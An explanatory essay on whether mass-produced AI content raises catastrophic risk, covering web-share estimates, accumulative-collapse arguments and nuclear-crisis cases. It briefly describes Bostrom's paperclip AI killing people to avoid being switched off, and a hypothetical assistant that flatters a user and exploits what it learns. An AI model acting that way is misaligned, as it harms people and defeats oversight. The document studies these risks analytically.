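# Does mass-produced AI content raise the risk of catastrophe?

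## What is claimed, and how much AI content there is

Generative AI models are programs that produce text, images, audio, video or code on request. They have brought the cost of making such material close to zero, and people and companies have published a lot of it since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Some researchers argue that the quantity of this material, much of which is poor or false, makes catastrophes more likely because it damages the information people and governments act on. Others think the damage is exaggerated, or real but far from catastrophic.

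A small case from 2023, which did not lead to war, illustrates the worry. Global Village Space, a website that presented itself as a Pakistani news outlet, published a story that the psychiatrist of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had killed himself. The psychiatrist seems never to have existed, according to the Reuters Institute's *AI-generated slop is quietly conquering the internet*. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, judged the site to be AI-generated. The story cost almost nothing to make, but social media users reposted it, and state television in Iran, whose government is hostile to Israel, covered it.

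The claim that such content raises the risk of catastrophe can mean three things. In the direct version, a fabricated story or video sets off a war or a financial panic that would not otherwise have happened. In the risk-factor version, the content causes no catastrophe by itself but makes others more likely or worse (some authors call this a "threat multiplier"). For example, a pandemic or a border clash begins for unrelated reasons, and officials and the public handle it badly because they cannot tell good reports from bad ones. In the accumulative version, which its defenders call the accumulative hypothesis, thousands of stories like the one about the psychiatrist, none of them important alone, combine with many other lesser AI harms to weaken a society over the years, until a shock that it could once have absorbed causes irreversible collapse.

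### Slop and catastrophe

AI-generated content is text, images, audio, video or code produced wholly or mainly by a generative model. AI slop is low-quality AI-generated content made in bulk and published with little care for accuracy or usefulness.

Not everyone would accept that second definition. On 5 March 2026 Columbia University brought together 20 people from technology companies, universities, journalism and policy groups to discuss slop. They did not agree on a definition, according to *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (Weedon, François and Ponak, 2026). One lasting disagreement was whether the word should carry a judgement. Some people enjoy content that critics dismiss as slop, such as "Italian Brainrot", a series of deliberately absurd AI-made characters that became popular in early 2025. Some of this content also has serious uses. In 2024 Venezuelan media organisations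 used AI-generated newsreaders to help shield the journalists who had done the reporting.

Jessica Silbey and Woodrow Hartzog, law professors at Boston University whom Solove (2026) quotes in *What's AI Slop?*, take the opposite view. They define slop as output that takes little effort to make, burdens its recipients and tends to degrade the field it enters. This definition captures what annoys people about slop, but it also makes slop harmful by definition, so whether slop does damage is no longer an open question.

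Weedon and colleagues describe an experiment at Northeastern University in which professional editors judged whether news articles and answers to questions were slop. Their judgements were subjective but reflected recognisable concerns about usefulness, accuracy and style, and existing automated tools could not reliably reproduce them. Because there is no dependable way to count slop across the web, researchers count all AI-generated text, both good and bad.

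"Catastrophe" also needs a threshold. In a 2026 survey of experts, the threshold was harm on the scale of a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses. The covid-19 pandemic passed it several times over, and Hurricane Katrina passed it in 2005 on financial losses alone. An existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, is far worse. A million deaths is roughly one in every 8,000 people now alive, while extinction would kill everyone and prevent any future generations. Evidence that false content could worsen an epidemic or a bank run is therefore relevant to the lower threshold, but may not be relevant to existential catastrophe.

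### How much there is

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited. They sampled pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly copies a large part of the open web. They ran the pages through two AI detectors, which are programs that look for patterns typical of machine writing, and corrected for the detectors' mistakes.

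Their statistical model is elaborate, but the idea behind the correction is simple. Suppose a share *p* of pages is AI-written, and a detector catches a fraction *s* of those pages and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the rest. Then

share flagged = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

and anyone who knows *s* and *f* can solve for *p*. To estimate *f*, Visokay and colleagues used pages archived before 2022, when hardly anyone was publishing AI text, and treated the flags as false alarms. To estimate *s*, they used collections of text whose origin was known. Their main detector wrongly flagged 4.5% of the old English-only pages and caught about 73% of the fully AI-written English test texts. At those rates, a web on which 33% of pages were AI-written would show up as 27% flagged.

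*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Pew Research Center, used the same archive and main detector as Visokay and colleagues. It found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages in July 2026, while Visokay and colleagues estimate 33% for pages wholly in English. Pew did not correct for missed text, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the detector would have had to miss about seven in ten AI-written pages. The rest may come from differences in the cut-offs and in how the teams prepared the pages. Visokay and colleagues stripped out menus and dropped pages with little main text, while Pew used the body text of each page. Together, the two studies support little more than aRange of between a tenth and a third of English pages.

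The AI share is higher in counts of new pages, which leave out everything people wrote before the tools existed. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, estimate that roughly 35% of newly published websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, covers only articles and list-style pieces and classes 49.9% of them as mostly AI-written in early 2026. The highest figure, 74%, is from Ahrefs, which sells software for search marketing. Law (2025), in *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)*, counted every page with any AI text in it. Only 2.5% of the same pages were entirely AI-written, so the figure depends heavily on whether partly AI-written pages count. Ahrefs was about to release the detector it used, and Law gives no error rates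 for it.

| Measured by | Sample | What counted as AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million pages in all languages, archived January 2019 to August 2026 | Written or edited by a model; two detectors, corrected for error | 24% in August 2026 |
| Bestvater and colleagues | 10,000 English pages archived in July 2026 | Written or substantially edited by a model; one detector | 10% |
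| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived sites, sampled monthly, August 2022 to May 2025 | Generated or assisted; one detector | About 35% by mid-2025 |
| Graphite | 55,400 English articles dated January 2020 to March 2026 | Mostly AI-written; average of three detectors | 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026 |
| Law | 900,000 new English pages, one per domain, April 2025 | Any AI text; Ahrefs' own detector | 74.2% |

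The trends differ too. Graphite's share has stayed near one half since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues find that growth has sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 points a year since. These findings are partly compatible, because Graphite measures newly published pages and Visokay and colleagues measure all pages still online, where the AI share keeps rising as new pages are added. But a steady AI share among new pages would not normally make the overall share rise faster. The recent growth probably comes from pages that Graphite leaves out, such as the sites of small businesses and local organisations. On any of these measures, Europol, the European Union's police agency, was far off when it estimated in 2022 that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, a forecast cited in Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

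Some of the text appears on sites built to pass as news outlets. NewsGuard calls them AI content farms, and Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, had counted 3,006 of them in 16 languages by March 2026. To qualify, a site must publish a substantial amount of AI text with little human oversight, fail to disclose it clearly, and look to an average reader like the work of journalists. NewsGuard found 49 in its first search, in 2023. By March 2026 it was finding 300 to 500 new ones a month, using detection software to pick out candidates and analysts to check them (NewsGuard, 2026). Many make their money from automatically placed advertising, though NewsGuard links 358 to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation.

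NewsGuard sells this list to advertisers and so has a reason to stress the problem, but its count is more likely too low than too high. The French journalist Jean-Marc Manach had identified more than 15,000 AI-made news sites in French alone by July 2026, as Jordaan (2026) reports in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*. Fewer than 300 operators run most of these sites.

The evidence is thinner for video in social media feeds. Weedon and colleagues cite a February 2026 *New York Times* investigation of more than 1,000 YouTube Shorts (short clips) that YouTube had recommended to young children. The reporters found that the recommendation system heavily promoted AI-generated clips. One children's channel had posted as many as 50 new videos in a day. The investigation covered one age group on one platform and did not estimate the AI-generated share of feeds in general. Dolezal and colleagues,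 who studied only text, call for web-wide counts of AI-generated images and video.

### Detection errors and unread pages

All the web-page shares depend on detectors, whose error rates vary a good deal with the text. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors. On 495 passages of human writing, two made no mistakes and the third wrongly flagged 4% as AI-written. All three caught nearly all the text that models wrote from a plain request. When the models were shown five passages by an author and imitated the style, the detectors missed between 10% and 18% of the results, and about a quarter in scientific writing. Graphite's own check found average error rates below 2%, but it used articles that nobody had tried to disguise.

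AI text is even harder to detect on ordinary web pages. The main detector that Visokay and colleagues used flagged 28.5% of pre-2022 pages that mixed English with another language, and it caught only 36% of the non-English AI text in tests. Their correction accounts for such errors on average, though less reliably outside English. It can do little about people who deliberately hide their use of AI, and some of them, such as propagandists and fraudsters, matter more to an argument about catastrophe than the average business with a website.

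A published page may also go unread. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the other sites linking to them. AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages on the lowest-ranked sites and 11.6% of pages on the highest-ranked sites. The difference matters because attention is concentrated on relatively few sites. Across the whole period, someone following links at random would have spent about 30% of the time on the top 900 or so domains, which held about 4% of the pages.

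Search engines also seem to filter out AI content. According to the technology site Notebookcheck, Graphite's 2025 research found that only 14% of the content ranking in Google searches was AI-generated, and that humans wrote 82% of the articles ChatGPT cited. The Reuters Institute quotes Tony Stubblebine, chief executive of the blogging platform Medium, as saying that most of the detectable AI stories in the unfiltered feeds for certain topics had no views. He was defending his own platform, but his claim is consistent with the other evidence.

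None of this applies to recommendation feeds, where software chooses what people watch and links matter little. Individual stories can also reach many people even when average readership is low. The story about Netanyahu's psychiatrist reached its larger audience through the accounts and the television channel that repeated it.

### From output to catastrophe

All three versions of the claim rely on some form of the same argument, that more AI output degrades information, that degraded information leads to worse decisions or lost trust, and that these cause a catastrophe or make one worse. The conclusion follows only if every step holds.

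The chain begins with output, which can grow because of faster models. "Faster" can mean that models produce output more quickly and cheaply, or that developers improve and release them more often. More output does not necessarily cause information degradation, a fall in how easily people and institutions can find, recognise and agree on true information. Dolezal and colleagues found that websites became more alike in meaning as AI text spread, but found no significant rise in false statements. Degradation could still result from a verification gap, in which people and machines produce claims faster than anyone can check them, or from model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy in models that developers train repeatedly on the output of earlier models.

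The next step in the argument is that bad information changes behaviour. Weedon and colleagues note that information scientists warned long before generative AI that information overload can damage judgement and trust. A government might act on a false report, or people might stop believing true ones. When people doubt true reports, liars can more easily dismiss real evidence as AI-made, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend.

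The last step is different in each version of the claim. In the direct version, one bad decision has to be enough to cause the catastrophe. In the risk-factor version, a crisis has to be already under way or close, and poor information has to change how it turns out. The accumulative version involves a slower process that is harder to observe, in which the damage has to keep building for years, without levelling off or prompting a repair, until a society can no longer recover from a shock.

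## The case that small harms accumulate into collapse

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Carnegie Mellon University philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh sets out the accumulative hypothesis in detail. Kasirzadeh argues that many smaller AI harms could slowly weaken markets, political institutions and trust between citizens, until one further shock makes society collapse permanently.

She contrasts this with what she calls the decisive hypothesis, which holds that an existential catastrophe would be a single abrupt event, usually caused by a superintelligent AI. The standard example is a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI far more capable than any human has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It kills people because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain material it could use. Slop and false news stories play no role in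 this kind of catastrophe.

Toby Ord, a philosopher of existential risk whom Kasirzadeh quotes, defines a catastrophe as "a single decisive event", rather than a combination of events that are bad in sum. This definition hardly conflicts with Kasirzadeh's argument, because her scenario also ends in a sudden collapse, which Ord could call the decisive event. But his definition draws attention to the final shock, while Kasirzadeh wants researchers to study the years before it, when the same shock would have done limited damage.

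If Kasirzadeh is right, enough social harm can become existential. This matters for AI-generated content because researchers usually class misinformation as a social risk, separate from existential ones. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, drew that line in a 2023 CNN interview, saying that the worries of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru were different from his own and not "existentially serious".

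### The perfect storm

Her main example is a scenario set in 2040, when AI runs much of daily life. She calls it "the perfect storm MISTER", after the initials of its harms: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

Several problems have been growing together. Deepfakes (convincing fake video, images or audio) and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. People who fall for one manipulation become easier targets for the next. Fake messages imitate friends and relatives, so private channels are no safer than public ones. Criminals have linked hacked household devices into networks that attack power grids. Laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop pathogens. Governments, including democratic ones, watch their citizens constantly, and many people censor themselves. Automation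 has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The world economy has split into American-led and Chinese-led blocs.

In this scenario, civilisation survives these harms until an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Financial markets, already unstable, crash, and riots break out. Years of fabricated media have left people divided and distrustful, which makes order harder to restore. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks also start to fail. Every government is busy with its own emergency, so nobody organises an international response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and the damage may become permanent.

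In Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario, information degradation mainly hampers the recovery from the blackout rather than causing it. If people trusted the news, officials could tell them when the power would return and where to find food, and most would believe it. In the scenario many would not, so a blackout that might have meant one bad week turns into something worse.

The other harms interact in similar ways. Kasirzadeh relies on systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another. Some harms reinforce themselves, as when a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance. Others pass from one system to the next, as when one AI model's error becomes another model's input. Together the harms are dangerous because each reduces society's ability to correct the rest, so society can't simply deal with them one at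 a time.

As an argument about AI-generated content, though, the scenario has two weaknesses. First, it includes so many kinds of harm that we can't tell how much the false content contributed. A simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents could kill many people even in a country with reliable news. Second, the content in the scenario is mostly deliberate, convincing deception aimed at particular people. Most slop is careless and has no particular target, so it would have to cause harm in some other way.

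### Damage from sheer quantity

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) describe one way small harms could accumulate into collapse. Because of the verification gap, they expect huge quantities of synthetic material to drown out accurate, verifiable information over time. Better imitations make each check harder. Some people decide that checking is futile and give up, which Grey and Segerie call "epistemic learned helplessness". Others stop consulting human experts and ask AI systems, which are always available and sound authoritative. Recommendation systems, which used to choose among existing posts, increasingly shape what gets made for each viewer, so people have fewer facts in common.

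Small harms can accumulate into collapse without anyone intending it. A newspaper short of money uses AI to cut costs. A platform filters out harmful posts, and the posts that get through are the ones that look trustworthy, whether or not they are. Research institutions use AI to publish faster, and some of the papers may contain invented citations. Each decision makes sense for the people who take it. Fact-checking methods still exist, but using them takes more time or money than most people will spend. Trust in fact-checkers also falls as people's need for them grows.

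This account fits slop much better than Kasirzadeh's scenario. Its weak point is the claim about drowning, which depends on what people read, not how much text exists. AI text is less common on the sites that attract the most links, and Dolezal and colleagues found no significant rise in false statements as it spread. Grey and Segerie describe a possible process but do not measure how far it has gone.

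In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a broader argument about culture, which for them includes beliefs, values and practices as well as art and media. The title refers to a slow, permanent loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in all three. Until now, they argue, ideas have needed people in order to survive. A movement that ruined its followers tended to disappear when their community lost out to others. This limited how much harm terrible ideologies could do, though it did not prevent them. Once AI systems write, select and pass on much of a culture, an idea can spread even if it is bad for the people who hold it.

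Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, an emotionally volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and these texts entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies, including Llama 3.1, would then adopt the character after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues say the harm was small. Still, the case shows a pattern of behaviour spreading from one AI system to others through published text, without anyone intending it.

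Over the past few decades, people have slowly learned to be wary of spam, online radicalisation and addictive feeds. Kulveit and colleagues call these learned defences cultural "antibodies" and fear that AI will produce new kinds of manipulation faster than people can learn to resist them.

Kulveit and colleagues consider a permanent loss of human influence an existential catastrophe, even if it came about gradually. It could happen without a shock or a collapse. People might live comfortably, with more art and entertainment than ever, while losing the ability to steer their own culture.

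The researcher Tom Davidson, in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, accepts that the old limit on harmful ideas would weaken once the economy no longer needed human labour, but he doubts that culture would then escape human control. He argues that people would still own most of the wealth, so their tastes would decide which content succeeds. People exploited by AI content would visibly do badly and lose status, and others would copy those who were flourishing. Davidson does not think this settles the matter. Copying is slow, and it works only if people can see who is doing well and why. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about speed, it may come too late.

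### The comparison with social media

Some evidence suggests that small effects add up, but most of it concerns individuals. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) draws its evidence from research on social media. One study it cites found that people who received approval for expressing moral outrage became more likely to express it again. Another found that the link between social media use and well-being was positive for some adolescents, negative for others and small or absent for the rest. Checking posts one at a time would not reveal either pattern.

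Li and colleagues think AI safety work has a similar blind spot, which they call trajectory neglect. Safety tests usually evaluate single answers, and public debate concentrates on vivid disasters, so harms that develop over months of ordinary use get less attention than they deserve. Their hypothetical example is a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Every reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, but over many sessions the assistant keeps endorsing the same story, and the user finds it harder to consider any other.

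They say this scenario is illustrative and is not evidence that such a drift happens in every system. They also describe a longer loop, in which flattery keeps the user talking, the user reveals more, and the system exploits what it has learned, but they acknowledge that existing studies do not establish the complete loop. They discuss a four-week trial of chatbot use in which the conditions researchers assigned had no significant effect on the outcomes measured. People who chose to use the chatbot more did fare worse, but their problems may have led to the heavy use, not resulted from it.

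The comparison therefore supports the modest claim that a series of acceptable items can do harm that no single item would. Li and colleagues apply it mainly to conversations with assistants, not to published content, and they do not argue that the harm ends in collapse. The social media research gives some reason to doubt that it would. People choose content that fits their views, and that content shapes what they choose next, but Li and colleagues note that this cycle does not always escalate, because other experiences can weaken it.

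### Missing brakes

Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the accumulation scenarios leave out nearly everything that could have this braking effect. Feedback can amplify a change, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker, or dampen it, as a thermostat does. Jedlička finds only the amplifying kind in the papers by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues, where society slides towards disaster while people look on.

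That criticism is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh. Her diagram of rising risk includes dips for local recoveries, and she lists as an open problem how to recognise when dampening feedback can no longer contain a crisis. But the criticism largely stands, because she assumes that the recoveries will fall short and does not show why they must.

Jedlička's first omission is conflict. People who lose out to a technology organise against it. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s, though the direct effects were often short-lived. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt and regulate AI at different speeds, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely.

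Jedlička also thinks the scenarios ignore how people interpret events. A sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will. A belief can also prevent what it predicts, as when people who think AI is ruining public life act before it does. He calls the large-scale version of this effect a "social singularity", a break in social life caused by the expectation of transformative AI before the technology arrives.

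Resistance does not always reduce the danger, because a society that fights over a new technology may avoid a slow decline but end up at war. One of Jedlička's own examples is the printing press, which allowed the ideas of the Reformation to spread. He thinks it plausible that early printing contributed to the conflicts that followed, including the Thirty Years' War, which killed millions of people. He also concedes that past success is a poor guide, because only societies that survived can draw lessons from it, and that some paths may still end in the disempowerment Kulveit and colleagues describe.

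The best reply for defenders is that people resist only what they can see. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh makes this point in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, using the example of banks. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so the system kept absorbing shocks and no failure prompted stricter rules. By the time the weakness was obvious, the crisis had begun. She adds that decisions about AI tend to come up one at a time. Each new system adds so little risk that a cautious regulator would approve it, even one that would reject all of them together.

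Other authors give further reasons to think the brakes could fail. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that AI systems which select information to hold attention will favour urgent, emotional stories over slow structural problems. Politicians would then tend to neglect a gradual decline. Kulveit and colleagues warn that solving a problem in one area can cause harm in another. If a state protects its citizens from harmful AI content by deciding what may circulate, it gains power over how they understand the world, and they become less able to hold it to account.

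These replies make unnoticed decline plausible, but they do not show that it leads to collapse. The financial crisis was a warning, and the banking system was repaired after it. Central banks made much more use of stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope with sudden losses. Slop is also much easier to notice than a thin cash reserve. People often complain about it, although they may still miss its effect on how a country would handle an emergency.

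### Collapse or a worse but stable society

A toy model with invented numbers shows where the two sides part. Let *L* be the amount of resilience a society has lost, from 0 to 100. AI harms add *d* points to the loss each year, and the society repairs a tenth of whatever it has lost:

yearly change in *L* = *d* − 0.1 × *L*

If *d* is 5, the loss grows until it reaches 50 and then stops, because repair has caught up with damage. People push back harder as things get worse, much as Jedlička expects, and the society ends up worse but stable. Now suppose that the harms also damage the means of repair, such as trusted information and working institutions. Repair then weakens as the loss grows:

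yearly change in *L* = *d* − 0.1 × *L* × (1 − *L*/100)

In this version, repair can never exceed 2.5 points a year, and if the yearly harm *d* is greater than that, the society declines until it collapses. If *d* is smaller, the loss levels off, but a large enough shock can still push it past a point of no return, after which the decline never stops. With *d* at 2, the loss settles at about 28 and the point of no return is about 72, so the society can survive a shock of up to about 45 points. With *d* at 2.4, the loss settles at 40 and the point of no return is 60, so the society can survive a shock of only up to 20 points. Raising the yearly harm by a fifth therefore means that the society can no longer survive a shock of 30 points.

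Small harms can accumulate into collapse only if they keep coming and weaken societies' ability to repair the damage faster than they prompt repairs. The failures must also reach most of the world, because countries that stayed intact could help the others recover. Even without collapse, AI-generated content could leave societies permanently less well informed and make particular emergencies, including nuclear crises, deadlier.

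An existential catastrophe also requires that the survivors never rebuild, which is the least supported part of the case. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly covid-19 became a global emergency. Covid shows that a shock can spread everywhere, but the world recovered from it, so it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent. Grey and Segerie themselves note that irrecoverable collapse is possible, but that some have argued it is extremely unlikely.

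The hypothesis is hard to test, because a society that copes well with a crisis may be robust or may not yet have reached its tipping point. How fast it recovers is more informative. In the second version of the toy model, a society with no yearly harm repairs half of a small setback in about 7 years. The same repair takes about 15 years when *d* is 2 and about 34 years when *d* is 2.4. If the accumulative hypothesis is true and the damage is already well advanced, countries should be taking longer to recover from comparable outbreaks, bank failures and disputed elections as AI content spreads. Steady or faster recoveries, especially in the countries with the most AI content, would count against it.

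Researchers have started to build tools that could help with such a test. The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework (Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) uses indicators of how vulnerable a society is to advanced AI and how well it can cope with harm and adapt. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) extends the framework to companies that deploy AI agents and tries it out on Microsoft's public documents. These indicators describe how a society has prepared for harm more than how it has recovered from it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes efforts to build resilience to AI as "uneven and largely untested". Vredenburgh recommends something closer to central banks' stress tests, but says that researchers still have to work out how to measure how vulnerable social systems are to AI.

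## The case that degraded information makes existing crises more dangerous

In the risk-factor version of the claim, false content raises the risk of catastrophe by making officials handle a crisis worse, which can happen without a long decline. Researchers have developed this argument most fully for nuclear escalation, in which a conflict grows until someone uses a nuclear weapon. A nuclear war could kill far more than a million people, so even a small rise in its likelihood would matter.

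Herbert Lin, a senior research scholar at Stanford University, argues that degraded information makes existing crises more dangerous in *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published in March 2026. He counts falsehoods, provocative posts, true but misleading claims, and material that merely distracts people as corrupting information. On this view, slop could add to the danger without deceiving anyone, by using up attention that officials need elsewhere. Most of his examples, though, are deliberate fakes, such as invented eyewitness accounts and altered satellite data. Language models let people with little expertise make such fakes in bulk, so he expects many more groups to try.

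### How false content could worsen a nuclear crisis

In a passage that the Genetic Literacy Project republished as *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment* (2026), Lin argues that fakes can shape officials' first assessment of an event, overload analysts, leave less time to decide and exploit mental biases.

First assessments matter because leaders under pressure tend to fix on the earliest ideas they hear, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first few days, but they had time to reconsider and dropped them.

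Overload can do harm even if analysts never believe a fake. An analyst who sees a plausible report that missile launchers have left their base has to look into it. A team might be able to check ten such reports a day, but if it gets a thousand, it has to rush the checks or leave most of the reports unread, perhaps including the true one.

According to AI Frontiers, officials have traditionally had roughly 15 to 30 minutes to confirm an incoming strike and choose a response. Hypersonic glide weapons, which steer around sensors and defences, could reduce that to less than ten. Missiles, not fake videos, set these limits, but officials would have to rule out any fake within the same few minutes.

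The psychologist Paul Slovic and Lin argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026) that existing AI systems could overwhelm leaders with information and amplify their blind spots during a crisis.

A fake would be most dangerous if it seemed to confirm another mistake. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false, partly because the system showed only five missiles, far fewer than he expected in a real first strike. *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (2025), an article in *Foreign Affairs*, suggests that a deepfake could persuade a leader that a first strike was under way. A video alone probably couldn't persuade a government with working radar and satellites. But if the radar had already raised a false alarm, convincing footage of missile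 launches might persuade the government that the attack was real.

Lin's three hypothetical scenarios are set in a crisis over Taiwan, a confrontation between the United States and North Korea, and a European crisis triggered by a NATO exercise, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' newsletter (2026). Drollette (2026), in *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat*, explains that AI could contaminate intelligence in such crises and disrupt the signals that nuclear-armed states use to show each other their intentions. Those signals matter during a military exercise because troops move and bombers fly much as they would before an attack, and the other side relies on announcements and past practice to tell the difference. A forged order or a fabricated speech could make a routine exercise look like cover for an attack.

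Officials who know that fakes are common should trust each alarming report less, which complicates the argument. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one crisis in a thousand involves a real plan for a nuclear strike, and that a real plan would produce an alarming video nine times in ten. If similar fakes appear in 1% of the other crises, an official who sees such a video should put the chance of a real strike at about 8%. If fakes appear in 20% of them, the official should put it at less than 0.5%. Calm, well-informed officials would therefore become harder to fool as fakes spread, but they would also learn less from genuine footage.

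So the fear that a fake will provoke a strike depends on officials failing to make this adjustment, perhaps because they are rushed or frightened. A little evidence about how military staff react comes from a NATO experiment in which Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, inserted deepfakes into a realistic war scenario for experienced planners. Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military's deepfake weakness* presents the result as a warning, but Reality Defender profits from such warnings.

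### Russia's "dirty bomb" claim

The most serious real case began on 23 October 2022, when Russian state media reported that Ukraine was close to finishing a "dirty bomb", a conventional bomb that scatters radioactive material. Ukraine would supposedly set it off on its own territory and blame Russia. The state news agency RIA Novosti attributed the story to "credible sources in various countries", according to Detector Media, a Ukrainian media watchdog.

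At the time, Ukrainian advances threatened to trap about 25,000 Russian troops on the west bank of the Dnipro River, near Kherson. American officials already feared that Russia might use a nuclear weapon, partly because of intercepted conversations within the Russian military. They worried that the dirty-bomb story was meant as a pretext.

*Six Days in October*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, follows the crisis day by day. On 23 October Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, called his American, British, French and Turkish counterparts to repeat the claim. The United States, Britain and France quickly rejected it in a joint statement. The next day Igor Kirillov, the general in charge of Russia's radiological defence forces, said his troops were preparing to operate on contaminated ground. He also said two Ukrainian organisations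 had orders to build the bomb and were in the final stage of the work, as AFP reported in The Moscow Times' *Russia Claims Ukraine in 'Final Stage' of Creating 'Dirty Bomb'* (2022).

President Vladimir Putin repeated the claim on the 26th, the same day he oversaw Russia's annual nuclear drill. Shoigu called the Indian and Chinese defence ministers, and the Indian minister told him that neither side should use nuclear or radiological weapons. On the 27th Putin said that Russia had no political or military reason to use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. The campaign stopped abruptly after the last urgent warning on the 28th. On 3 November inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whom Ukraine had invited, reported finding no sign of undeclared nuclear activity at three sites. Shoigu publicly ordered the withdrawal from Kherson on the 9th, and his ministry declared it complete on the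 11th.

Western governments never believed the story, but they worried more about not knowing why Russia was telling it. On the 25th, President Joe Biden said he did not know whether Russia was preparing a false-flag attack. CSIS lists five explanations that still seem plausible: preparation for nuclear use, a veiled threat, a sincere Russian belief, an attempt to frighten Russians into supporting the war, and a distraction. It finds the threat explanation relatively weak, because Russia made no clear demands and American officials saw no unusual movements of its nuclear forces. Analysts interviewed by AFP during the crisis leaned towards the view that Russia was trying to scare Ukraine's supporters or create a distraction (*Analysts say Moscow's 'dirty bomb' claims just a diversion*, SpaceWar, 2022).

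Polina Sinovets takes a darker view in *At the brink* (2026), from the same Bulletin issue as Lin's article. According to Drollette's summary, she argues that Putin wanted to justify a possible nuclear strike in advance and to intimidate Ukraine and its allies while the Russian army escaped across the river.

AI probably had little to do with this. Drollette writes that Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation, but the CSIS chronology consists of phone calls, briefings, letters and speeches, and mentions no deepfakes. The crisis also ended a month before ChatGPT came out. Russian media had been making similar accusations since before the invasion, often crudely. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Russian Misinformation About Ukrainian Radiological Weapons Capabilities and Intentions* records that in February 2022 the newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda concluded from Ukraine's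 request to NATO for protective clothing and gloves that Ukraine must be planning a man-made disaster.

A false claim can therefore make a nuclear crisis more dangerous even if its audience knows that it is false. Better fact-checking would have helped very little in October 2022, because Western officials did not know what Russia intended. Russia has since made similar claims. *Russia Concocts Fresh Ukrainian Bomb Claims* (Arms Control Today, 2026) reports that in February 2026 a Russian intelligence service accused France and Britain of considering a transfer of nuclear weapons to Ukraine, which French, British and Ukrainian officials quickly denied. On 1 December a Russian state news site was again discussing a Ukrainian dirty bomb and the harsh response it might bring (Maksim Aleshin, Vesti).

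### India and Pakistan, May 2025

AI-generated content played a clearer part in the fighting between India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers. In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and on 7 May attacked what it said were terrorist bases there. Four days of air and missile strikes followed.

Mainstream news outlets in India and Pakistan broadcast false reports that their own side had hit strategic targets and captured territory. Wan (2026) says that AI-generated content drove these stories, in *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). One deepfake showed Pakistan's military spokesman appearing to admit the loss of two jets, and several Indian outlets reported it as real. People also passed off old footage from other wars and clips from video games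 as scenes of the fighting. Many viewers seem to have believed what they saw, at least for a few hours.

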